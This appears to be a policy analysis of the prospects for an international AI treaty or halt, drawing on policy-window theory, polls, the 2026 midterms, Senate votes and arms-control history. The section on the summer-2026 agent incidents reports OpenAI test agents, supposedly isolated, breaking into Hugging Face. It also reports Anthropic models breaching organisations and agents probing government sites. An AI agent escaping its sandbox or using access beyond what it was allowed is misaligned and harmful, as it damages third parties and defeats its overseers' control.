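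Schiff acknowledges that the study has limits. He did all the coding himself, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have made the same choices, and he did not cover Congress, lobbying or private meetings. He also treated the five years as one block. His results therefore describe what was on the agenda but can't explain when a window opens. In 2023 he thought that the window for AI ethics had not yet closed, but that deep change might take new decision-makers or "an unprecedented crisis".

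### The opening to Myanmar

There is less research on windows in foreign policy, and it has the same bias towards success. Haacke (2021) argues in *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’* that studies of successful entrepreneurs make windows look easier to exploit than they are. Haacke proposes that the size of a window depends on four conditions: how well placed the entrepreneurs are, how contested the existing policy is, what geopolitical pressures exist and which ideas guide foreign policy. Chance also matters.

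His example is the US approach to Myanmar in 2009. Washington had tried for years to isolate the country's military rulers. In 2007 two foreign policy specialists, Michael Green and Derek Mitchell, published a plan for engagement. It greatly influenced the Obama administration, according to New Mandala's *American foreign policy towards Myanmar part 1*. Senator Jim Webb also argued for talks. The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news magazine, recalled that many people saw an opening when Obama took office promising to reverse his predecessor's foreign policy. The new administration began talking to the generals but kept the sanctions.

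This fits Kingdon's account well, because the proposal was ready two years before an election opened the window. The window was still small by Haacke's standard. The president could start a conversation on his own authority, but *The United States and Myanmar* describes how Congress resisted when the administration later wanted to work with Myanmar's armed forces. An AI agreement could also stall if it moved beyond talks and met resistance in Congress.

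*Unravelling President Obama's Myanmar Policy* instead identifies competition with China as the main reason for the change, based on documents and interviews with members of the policy elite. If that is right, another president might well have done much the same, and the entrepreneurs mattered less than an account focused on them suggests. A single case can't settle which explanation is correct. The same doubt applies to claims that an AI deal depends on Trump's character.

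### Shocks and the decline of attention

Many advocates expect a disaster to create the support for a treaty that argument has not. Schiff cites the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition of a focusing event as sudden, relatively uncommon, usually harmful and limited to a particular place. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event had more effect when an organised group of specialists was there to use it. Earthquake scientists and engineers could point Congress to a programme of research and safer building. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

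The broadest test gives little support to the idea that worse disasters bring more reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries, including those where nothing changed after a disaster. Governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor) to 5 (comprehensive). The study measured how much each country's average score changed between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, then checked whether it changed more where floods, storms and other hazards had been unusually frequent or severe in the earlier period.

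About three quarters of the 85 countries studied improved their policies, but disasters did not predict which ones. The correlation between disasters and policy change was very weak and slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Australia's death toll was almost three times its long-term average and Canada's was less than half of its own, yet policy hardly changed in either country.

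This result applies only loosely to AI. The governments graded themselves, and a modest rise in a national average is very different from a new treaty. Floods are also familiar, whereas the first AI disaster might reveal a danger that most officials had dismissed. But the study is a good reason to distrust any plan that assumes a disaster would be enough to produce a treaty.

Public attention also fades. In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a typical pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. Specialists worry about a problem while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly. People gradually realise what a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Many become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Downs noted that agencies and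 programmes set up during the alarm usually outlast it, as the US Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, has done. On this view, advocates should try to obtain something permanent before the public learns how much a solution would require. A decades-long halt to AI would be unusually vulnerable to fading attention, because it would keep requiring sacrifices long after the alarm had passed.

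### After ChatGPT, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and public interest in AI rose sharply, although there had been no disaster. Groups worried about extreme risks saw a policy window and asked for far stronger measures than they got. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Others wanted governments to monitor the supply of chips or to restrict large training runs by default.

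| Measure | Time after ChatGPT | Binding? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety promises by seven US companies | 8 months | No | Companies kept control of how to carry them out |
| President Biden's executive order | 11 months | Partly: developers had to report very large training runs | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | 11 months | No | Further summits followed |
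| British and American AI safety institutes | 11 months | No power to regulate | Both survived, under new names |
| EU AI Act enters into force | 20 months | Yes | Duties take effect in stages |
| California's safety bill, SB 1047 | 22 months | It would have been | Governor Newsom vetoed it |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the most substantial law on this list, in April 2021, before ChatGPT gave legislators a reason to add rules for general-purpose models. This fits Kingdon's point that proposals have to exist before a window opens.

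In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, concluded that the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He doubted that two years of effort had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. He thought that advocates had asked governments to regulate dangers that did not yet exist. Such rules impose immediate costs, while their benefits are delayed and invisible. Vivid warnings also lose credibility if the danger is slow to arrive. Briefings on AI-designed pathogens left some officials more alarmed than the evidence justified, and advocates' reputation suffered when later studies found that the models of the time posed limited risk.

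Kingdon assumed that people can interpret a problem in many ways, but Hemesath argues that researchers have neglected cases where knowledge is very uncertain. This criticism of the framework is relevant to AI because in 2023 officials did not know whether the predicted dangers were two or twenty years away.

Leicht also criticised the campaign for SB 1047 for uniting opponents who had not worked together before. He expected them to be quicker and more effective next time. He would have used the window for government institutes that could build up expertise and be trusted when risks became concrete. A writer in Education Week (2018) similarly complained that advocates of American school standards followed a doctrine of "policy windows above all" and ignored criticism while they were winning, which hurt them later.

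Events since 2024 support Leicht only in part. The US institute did outlast Biden's order, though the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name and changed its mission. But his forecast about the next attempt at legislation looks too pessimistic. In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The first bill's defeat apparently helped produce one he could accept. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

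Leicht's judgement also has the hindsight problem. He infers the window's size from how little it produced, and nobody can observe what a more modest campaign would have achieved. He concedes that if this was the only chance to act, advocates should have pushed harder. His case for waiting assumes that AI will cause visible, medium-sized harm before it causes a catastrophe.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

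Something like that happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

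The domestic response came mostly from the companies and the White House:

| Date in 2026 | Days after Hugging Face's disclosure | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 33 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | Company decision |
| 31 August | 46 | Anthropic reports halting external cyber tests and pausing riskier training | Company decision |
| 12 September | 58 | Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company; OpenAI pledges to match it | Voluntary |
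| 29 September | 75 | Trump and six technology companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 4 October | 80 | Trump names Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" | Appointment |

The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. By 7 October the incidents had led to no binding federal rule, although OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, which could lead to legislation but does not oblige the company to change how it trains its models.

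Other measures only look like responses to the July attack. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the big AI developers, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state had settled its terms by April 2026. A researcher who later attributed these measures to the attack would overstate its effect. *Timescape of disaster risk governance in contemporary Japan* raises a similar doubt about natural disasters. It questions whether one event can be matched to one policy change when the causes often go back much further.

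Even the accord's cause is hard to identify. Axios reported that as late as mid-September Trump was rejecting AI guardrails and saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. In the following two weeks, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, and it paused training of its latest models. Company leaders had meanwhile called publicly for a slower pace. Any of these could have changed the president's mind, or he may have wanted an agreement that would do him no political harm in Congress.

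Washington moved faster towards a similar kind of measure after the Hugging Face disclosure than after ChatGPT's release. Biden took almost eight months to obtain voluntary promises from companies, while Trump took 75 days. This modestly supports Leicht's view that concrete harm makes officials more willing to act, but it is weaker support for the hope that harm produces binding limits. The attack killed no one, and most people learned of it from company statements and technical reports, so it was a mild focusing event by Birkland's definition.

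It is too early to say that the window for a binding law has closed. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. If the summer of 2026 opened a window for binding federal limits on AI development, the slower precedent suggests that Congress should pass some by the end of 2027. If it has not, the episode should count as a window that produced no reform, unless a new shock has opened another window in the meantime.

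## Does public support for a treaty move governments?

Advocates of a treaty also rely on opinion polls, in which large majorities of Americans favour international limits on AI. The Baruch coalition quotes several of these results as a sign that a political window is open. Approval extends to Republicans, but it is mostly for agreements much milder than a ban on superintelligence, and few voters choose a candidate because of the issue.

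### The polls behind the figures

The coalition claims that 77% of US voters support a "strong international AI treaty". This figure almost certainly comes from a University of Maryland survey, which Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* for the university's Program for Public Consultation. Salvador also cites a 77% figure, but for a different proposal.

| Figure | What the question was about | Pollster, date and sample |
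|---|---|---|
| 77% in favour | A treaty to regulate large-scale AI, with an international agency to inspect it | University of Maryland, 16–23 February 2024, 3,610 registered voters |
| 77% in favour, 9% against | A deal between Trump and China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Salvador cites only "recent polling" |
| 63% think it likely | That "humans won't be able to control it anymore" | The coalition names none |
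| 53% think it somewhat or very likely | That "AI will destroy humanity" | The coalition names none |

The Maryland researchers gave respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, then asked for a recommendation. Experts on both sides had checked the material. Under the proposed treaty, member countries would accept inspections, protect large AI systems from hackers and make sure that operators could always shut the systems down. Asked whether the US "should actively work with other nations" to create the treaty, 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats said yes. Support was 70% even in the most Republican congressional districts.

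This is good evidence that Americans of both parties can accept international inspections once they have thought about them. But the respondents came from online panels that people join voluntarily, and by the end of the survey they knew far more about the proposal than an ordinary voter does. The treaty in the survey also didn't include a halt, so someone could fully support it and still oppose the MIRI draft.

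Salvador's figure is also 77%, but the match is a coincidence, and his figure is even weaker evidence of public support for a halt. The question he quotes includes the benefit of the deal, and few people will oppose "making sure terrorists can't use AI" to build weapons. The result may be a fair guide to how the public would receive a narrow agreement on terrorism.

The figure of 53% who expect AI to destroy humanity also depends on the wording, because "somewhat likely" allows for a lot of doubt. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which only 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. The two polls asked different questions of different groups, so the 20-point gap does not show that fear has fallen.

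Few polls ask about anything close to a ban. One was published in October 2025 alongside a statement against superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of US adults in that poll said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, reports in *The AI Safety Majority* that 82% of 1,007 likely voters wanted companies to hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they could show that it can be controlled. In these polls, most people therefore support a halt with a clear condition for ending it, but less than a third support a permanent ban.

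### When the question mentions China or costs

Many Americans who like the idea of a treaty doubt that China would keep it. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, 74% of respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI.

If that figure and the Maryland 77% applied to the same population, at least 77 + 74 − 100 = 51% of people would both want a treaty and expect China to cheat. Those views are compatible if people think inspections would catch the cheating. They suggest that a treaty without credible inspections would lose much of its support, so governments might find a vague agreement harder to defend at home than a stricter one.

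Raising the subject of China increases support for rapid AI development, but not to a majority. In the same conservative poll, the share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered China becoming the world leader. TIME reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters rejected the argument for racing ahead without regulation to beat China. When the University of Maryland asked about a ban on autonomous weapons, between 60% and 64% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an advantage, but 74% still backed a treaty.

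The evidence is weaker on whether people would accept a treaty's drawbacks. Kull and colleagues told respondents that preventive regulation can hamper innovation, but they didn't specify what people might lose under the proposed treaty. In a real ratification fight, companies could warn voters of lost jobs, falling share prices or worse AI products. Half of Americans in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, even though 57% called it bad for society. A decades-long halt would require many of them to give up something they value, and there is little evidence about how many would agree.

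### How much voters care

Support is which side people take on an issue, and salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Polls from the 2026 midterm elections give very different impressions of salience depending on the question.

In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). After the election, AI came last on the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's list of what drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet in NBC's exit polls, a majority said data centres were crucial or a major factor in their vote.

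These results can all be right. The first two questions made people choose one issue, and most chose something like the cost of living. The exit poll let them name as many major factors as they liked. *Reason* argues that anger over data centres is partly anger about prices, since voters worry most about electricity bills. That would explain why many people named data centres as a major factor but few chose them as their top issue.

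None of these questions concerned a treaty, which is more remote from daily life than a building that may raise the electricity bill. The ABC poll asked about several risks, and extinction came last:

| Risk from the growth of AI | Americans who call it high |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
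| Human extinction | 33% |

Low salience limits how many votes a senator can gain by supporting a treaty. As a rough calculation, suppose that 3% of voters would choose a candidate based on the treaty alone, and that they split 77 to 23 in support of it, like everyone else. Supporting the treaty would then gain a senator a net 3% × (0.77 − 0.23), or about 1.6% of the electorate. That can decide a close race, but most senators don't face one. The gain also disappears if the few voters who care most are mainly opponents, such as workers and investors who expect to lose money.

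### Do officials follow the polls?

Studies of American foreign policy have found less public influence than campaigners would hope. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page compared surveys of officials with surveys of the public, business leaders, labour leaders and experts from 1974 to 2002. Officials' views followed those of internationally minded business leaders most closely, and experts also seemed to matter. Once the researchers accounted for these groups, the general public had little or no effect. These correlations can't prove who persuaded whom, but for AI they suggest paying more attention to technology companies than to the 77%.

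Experiments are more encouraging. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave Israeli legislators a scenario about using military force and varied the level of public support described in it. The legislators were more willing to use force when the scenario described the public as supportive. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that showing some British members of parliament a poll about their country's military presence in the South China Sea shifted those members' own preferences.

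Both experiments recorded what politicians said in a survey. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson instead measured how New Mexico's legislators voted on a proposal for tax rebates in 2008. They polled voters and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators then voted much more in line with their constituents than the other half did. However, a tax rebate is very different from a treaty with China, and New Mexico's legislators had unusually few staff to tell them what voters wanted.

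Getting officials to look at a poll is also difficult. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online summary of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. A national figure of 77% in a fundraising appeal is likely to have even less effect. Advocates would probably do better to show senators whose votes are in doubt the results from their own states.

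### Employees, a bill and the populist right

Small groups can have more influence than a large, mildly interested majority if they have something that politicians or companies need. AI companies need their researchers, for example, and some of those researchers have become politically active. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give a further $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI regulation. He dropped the plan after massive pushback from staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

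Several employees at leading companies went further in September and endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, dates the bill's unveiling to 23 September, but MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates its introduction to 3 September.

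*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence broadly, including any AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

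One clause of the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world, and to use export controls for the same purpose. The bill would supply the domestic legislation that a treaty needs, though no American law can make China agree. The Associated Press judged it unlikely to pass. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

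A bill by two leading progressives is also poorly suited to winning Republican votes. The populist right does include critics of AI, such as Senator Hawley and Steve Bannon, who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. Byron Donalds, elected governor of Florida as a Republican, backed state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. But Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Republican voters are less alarmed than others. In the ABC poll, 24% of them saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. The AI Policy Institute found that Republicans favoured measures framed as national security more than Democrats did, with the widest gap, 11 points, on export controls. Beall's "competition floor" suits these voters better than a bill from Sanders does.

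### AI in the midterm elections

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. AI was part of many campaigns, but its effect is hard to separate from those of Trump's unpopularity and high prices.

The clearest votes were local ones on data centres, where opponents won 40 of 41 ballot contests. They passed 27 measures against development and defeated 13 that would have helped it. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes, according to Mills. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that big majorities of voters opposed building the centres in their own communities.

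This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of a treaty, because frontier AI depends on large data centres and voters from both parties have now shown that they will vote against data centres. But these voters have different motives from the advocates, and a resident who worries about water and electricity may be satisfied if the company builds elsewhere. Local bans also restrict American computing power without restricting China's, which is the one-sided slowdown that Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid.

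How well the AI industry's political money did depends on which races one counts. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, a network that supports stricter regulation and has funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked at the twelve competitive races called by the next morning and found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine. Most of that money came from crypto, so the count is weak evidence about AI money alone.

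*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with no contrast to offer. If so, the issue decided few races but shifted both parties' positions, which may matter more for a treaty that needs support from both.

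### Finding two thirds of the Senate

The election made the two-thirds Senate vote easier to reach, but it is still difficult. Democrats and allied independents held 47 seats before the election. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) lists gains in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina, and Miller and colleagues add South Carolina. These six gains bring the total to 53 if Democrats lost no seats elsewhere. The table assumes that every Democrat votes yes and all 100 senators are present. It also shows the 60 votes that an ordinary law needs to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate.

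| Democratic seats | Republicans needed for a treaty | Republicans needed for a law |
|---|---|---|
| 47 (before the election) | 20 of 53 | 13 of 53 |
| 53 (after six gains) | 14 of 47 | 7 of 47 |
| 57 (hypothetical) | 10 of 43 | 3 of 43 |

Public support has failed to get a treaty through the Senate before. In October 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions by 51 votes to 48, although roughly four in five Americans supported it in polls. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed because nearly all Republicans opposed it, and few of them had reason to fear losing their seats over it.

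A senator willing to vote for an AI treaty could cite the 71% support among Republicans in the Maryland survey to answer critics at home, but that support gives an unwilling senator little reason to change his mind. The 14 Republicans would probably have to come from security hawks and populists, who are much more likely to accept a verified agreement on terrorism or loss of control than a permanent ban. The public ranks these proposals in the same order.

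## Did past arms control treaties depend on short openings and hawkish leaders?

Republican senators have approved limits on weapons many times, usually when a Republican president had signed them, so winning 14 Republican votes for an AI treaty may be less hard than it sounds. Some advocates place their hopes in Trump because they believe that rivals can agree only during short openings, and that a leader with a tough reputation can make concessions that would ruin a softer one. The Senate record seems to support both ideas, and five attempts at arms control between 1921 and 1987 allow a rough test of them.

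### Five attempts at agreement

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at a cost none of them wanted to bear. In December 1920 Senator William Borah, a Republican, proposed that the three countries halve their naval construction. President Warren Harding, also a Republican, resisted at first after taking office in March 1921, but the Senate backed Borah by 74 votes to none. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes then planned in secret with a few naval officials, and he opened the Washington conference that November by naming the ships each navy should scrap. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would accept six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, although it was asking for seven. Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped their battleships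 but not the number of their cruisers, so they competed to build cruisers next.

The Baruch Plan was much closer in ambition to a ban on superintelligence. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, a group of American officials and experts designed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. President Truman, a Democrat, chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan in June 1946, partly because conservative senators trusted him. Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls worked, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December a United Nations commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended any real chance of adoption. Stalin was already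 racing to build his own bomb, so he might have rejected any American offer.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 built on five years of talks between American, British and Soviet diplomats, during which the public grew more worried about radioactive fallout. The two sides could not agree on inspections, which Washington thought necessary because an underground test can look like an earthquake. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a partial ban that left out underground tests. Moscow refused, but two months later the Cuban missile crisis gave both sides a strong reason to show that they could control their rivalry. The final talks, in July 1963, took less than two weeks. President Kennedy, a Democrat who had campaigned in 1960 on an alleged Soviet lead in missiles, won over the heads of the armed forces by promising them an active programme of underground testing. The Senate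 approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

President Johnson nearly began talks on long-range missiles in 1968, but he called off the announcement when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Richard Nixon, a Republican who had built his career on anti-communism, began the talks in November 1969. The Soviet Union was catching up in missiles by then, and both governments feared an expensive race between missile defences and the warheads needed to overwhelm them. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites. The interim agreement known as SALT I limited the construction of new long-range missile launchers for five years.

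The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) began as a 1981 American proposal that Moscow rejected. Its prospects changed when Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He and President Reagan came close to agreeing on far deeper cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, but failed because Reagan would not accept limits on his plan for missile defences in space. Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped making those limits a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. In December the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let inspectors verify the destruction.

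| Attempt | What opened the chance | Time from opening to outcome | US president | Earlier preparation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Cost of the naval race, pressure from the Senate | 14 months | Harding (Republican) | A few months of secret planning | Limits on battleships |
| Baruch Plan | Hiroshima | 17 months | Truman (Democrat) | An expert report | Nothing signed |
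| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis | 9 months | Kennedy (Democrat) | Four years of talks and a draft | Ban on tests except underground |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I | Soviet gains in missiles, fear of a costlier race | 30 months | Nixon (Republican) | Planning under Johnson | Limits on defences and launchers |
| INF Treaty | Gorbachev's rise to power | 33 months | Reagan (Republican) | A proposal from 1981 | One class of missile eliminated |

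### How short were the openings?

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. For example, counting from Reykjavik instead of Gorbachev's appointment shortens the INF opening to 14 months. Even so, none of the four successful negotiations depended on a single meeting. The Reykjavik summit failed but still led to a treaty, so advocates should be cautious about treating the next Trump–Xi meeting as the last chance.

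Openings also outlasted the leaders who created them. Kennedy died less than four months after the test ban was signed, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him the following year. Their successors still agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. An understanding between two governments can evidently survive a change of leaders if both countries still benefit from it.

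The best evidence for a short opening is SALT II, the successor to SALT I, which the United States never ratified. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. The discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's hearings, and Carter gave up on ratification after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) cites the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August. If he is right, a delay of a few months prevented ratification.

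Preparation mattered, as Kingdon would have expected. In 1963 and 1987, the leaders accepted modified versions of proposals that one side had already made and the other had rejected. The Washington conference shows that a government can also prepare quickly, but Hughes was limiting ships, which are easy to count. Governments would have to settle harder technical questions before they could limit AI training.

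The four agreements succeeded partly because they left room for competition. Navies built cruisers, testing continued underground, and the missile agreements of 1972 allowed both countries to put more warheads on each missile. The INF Treaty went furthest by removing a whole class of weapon, but both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Only the Baruch Plan tried to put an entire technology under international control, and it failed. One case can't prove that such plans always fail, but nothing in this record suggests that an opening that allowed a test ban would also allow a decades-long halt to AI development.

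Five famous cases also overstate the success rate, because people remember treaties better than missed chances. A naval conference in Geneva collapsed in 1927. The Paris summit of 1960 broke up after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. Johnson's talks never started, Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate, and the Senate rejected a complete test ban in 1999. Adding these five failures to the table lowers the success rate from four in five to four in ten. Counting every time leaders considered a deal and did nothing would probably lower it further.

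### Why voters might believe a hawk

Nixon and Reagan, the American presidents in two of the four successful negotiations, had clear reputations as hawks. Kennedy's reputation was mixed, and Harding is hard to classify. Agreement therefore did not require a hawkish president, though having one may have made it easier.

People often sum up this idea by saying that only Nixon could go to China. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, after the United States had refused for two decades to recognise China's communist government. Few Americans could accuse him of being soft on communism. Cukierman and Tommasi (1998) turned this intuition into a mathematical model in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*. The explanation here follows their 1995 draft.

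The model starts from a difference in knowledge. A government has specialists and secret intelligence, while voters have little reason to study foreign policy. Suppose that x measures how tough a policy is. A voter's preferred policy is

c + γ

where c is the voter's general taste for toughness and γ (gamma) stands for circumstances abroad. When γ is high, concessions are less likely to bring peace, so everyone wants a tougher policy. When it is low, everyone becomes more willing to compromise, though hawks remain tougher than doves.

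A leader's preferred policy is c + ε + γ. The extra term ε (epsilon) covers shifts inside the leader's party that outsiders can't see. Events then proceed in this order:

1. The leader learns γ and ε.
2. He proposes a policy.
3. Voters compare the proposal with his reputation and estimate γ.
4. They vote, before anyone can see whether the policy works.

Voters can't tell whether a dove who proposes concessions is responding to improved circumstances or following his usual preferences. But something unusual must have happened for a hawk to propose the same concessions. An improvement abroad is a plausible explanation, though a change in his party could also be the cause.

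A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can decide a vote. Assume that each leader proposes exactly what he prefers, whereas in the full model he also adjusts his proposal to help his re-election. The voters' best estimate of γ is then

w × (x − c)

where c is now the leader's usual position and w, between 0 and 1, is the share of surprising proposals' variation that comes from circumstances instead of hidden politics. Let the present policy and the middle voter's usual preference both be 50. The leader proposes a conciliatory policy of 20, and w is 0.5 unless his motives are unusually unpredictable.

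| Who proposes 20 | Usual position | Estimate of γ | What the middle voter now prefers | Middle voter's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hawk | 70 | −25 | 25 | The proposal (20) |
| A dove | 30 | −5 | 45 | The present policy (50) |
| A hawk with unpredictable motives (w = 0.2) | 70 | −10 | 40 | The present policy (50) |

The last row matters for any argument about Trump. A hawk convinces voters only if they think he would not have made the proposal without a good reason. If they believe he changes his mind easily or wants a prize, his proposal is weaker evidence that such a reason exists, and he loses much of his advantage over a dove.

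Cukierman and Tommasi find that parties mostly carry out moderate versions of the policies they are known for, while extreme changes are more likely to come from the other side. Modest steps towards peace should therefore usually come from doves, and dramatic ones from hawks. The opening to China fits this pattern, but SALT I does not, because it was a modest agreement concluded by a hawk. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues on which information can produce agreement from issues on which people disagree because of their values. On the second kind, a hawk's change of mind proves little.

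### Testing the idea on voters

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the hawk's advantage with survey experiments. Experiments help because hawks and doves have rarely faced identical situations. A dove may attempt reconciliation only when it seems safe, for example, which would make doves look more successful than they would in a fair comparison.

In a survey summarised on Good Authority, a political science website, respondents read about an American president, either a hawk or a dove, who made a peaceful gesture towards China or kept to the existing policy. The gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. Respondents then learned whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage of the United States, and rated the president again.

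The result supports the model on an important point, because the gesture was the same and only the leader's reputation differed. But hawks also lost support when they chose conciliation, though less than doves did. A survey also can't reproduce months of attack advertisements and hostile speeches by senators.

Most voters don't follow real treaties closely enough to make the inferences in the model. Kreps and colleagues note that in December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, a Pew survey found that 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Senators, rather than voters, had to decide whether to trust the president.

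### What doves pay for ratification

Kreps and colleagues therefore located the problem of trust in the Senate rather than the public. They argue that a dove can get a treaty ratified but has to give up more to do so. If the Democrat Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, they write, he could have gone to China, but "his ticket would have been more expensive".

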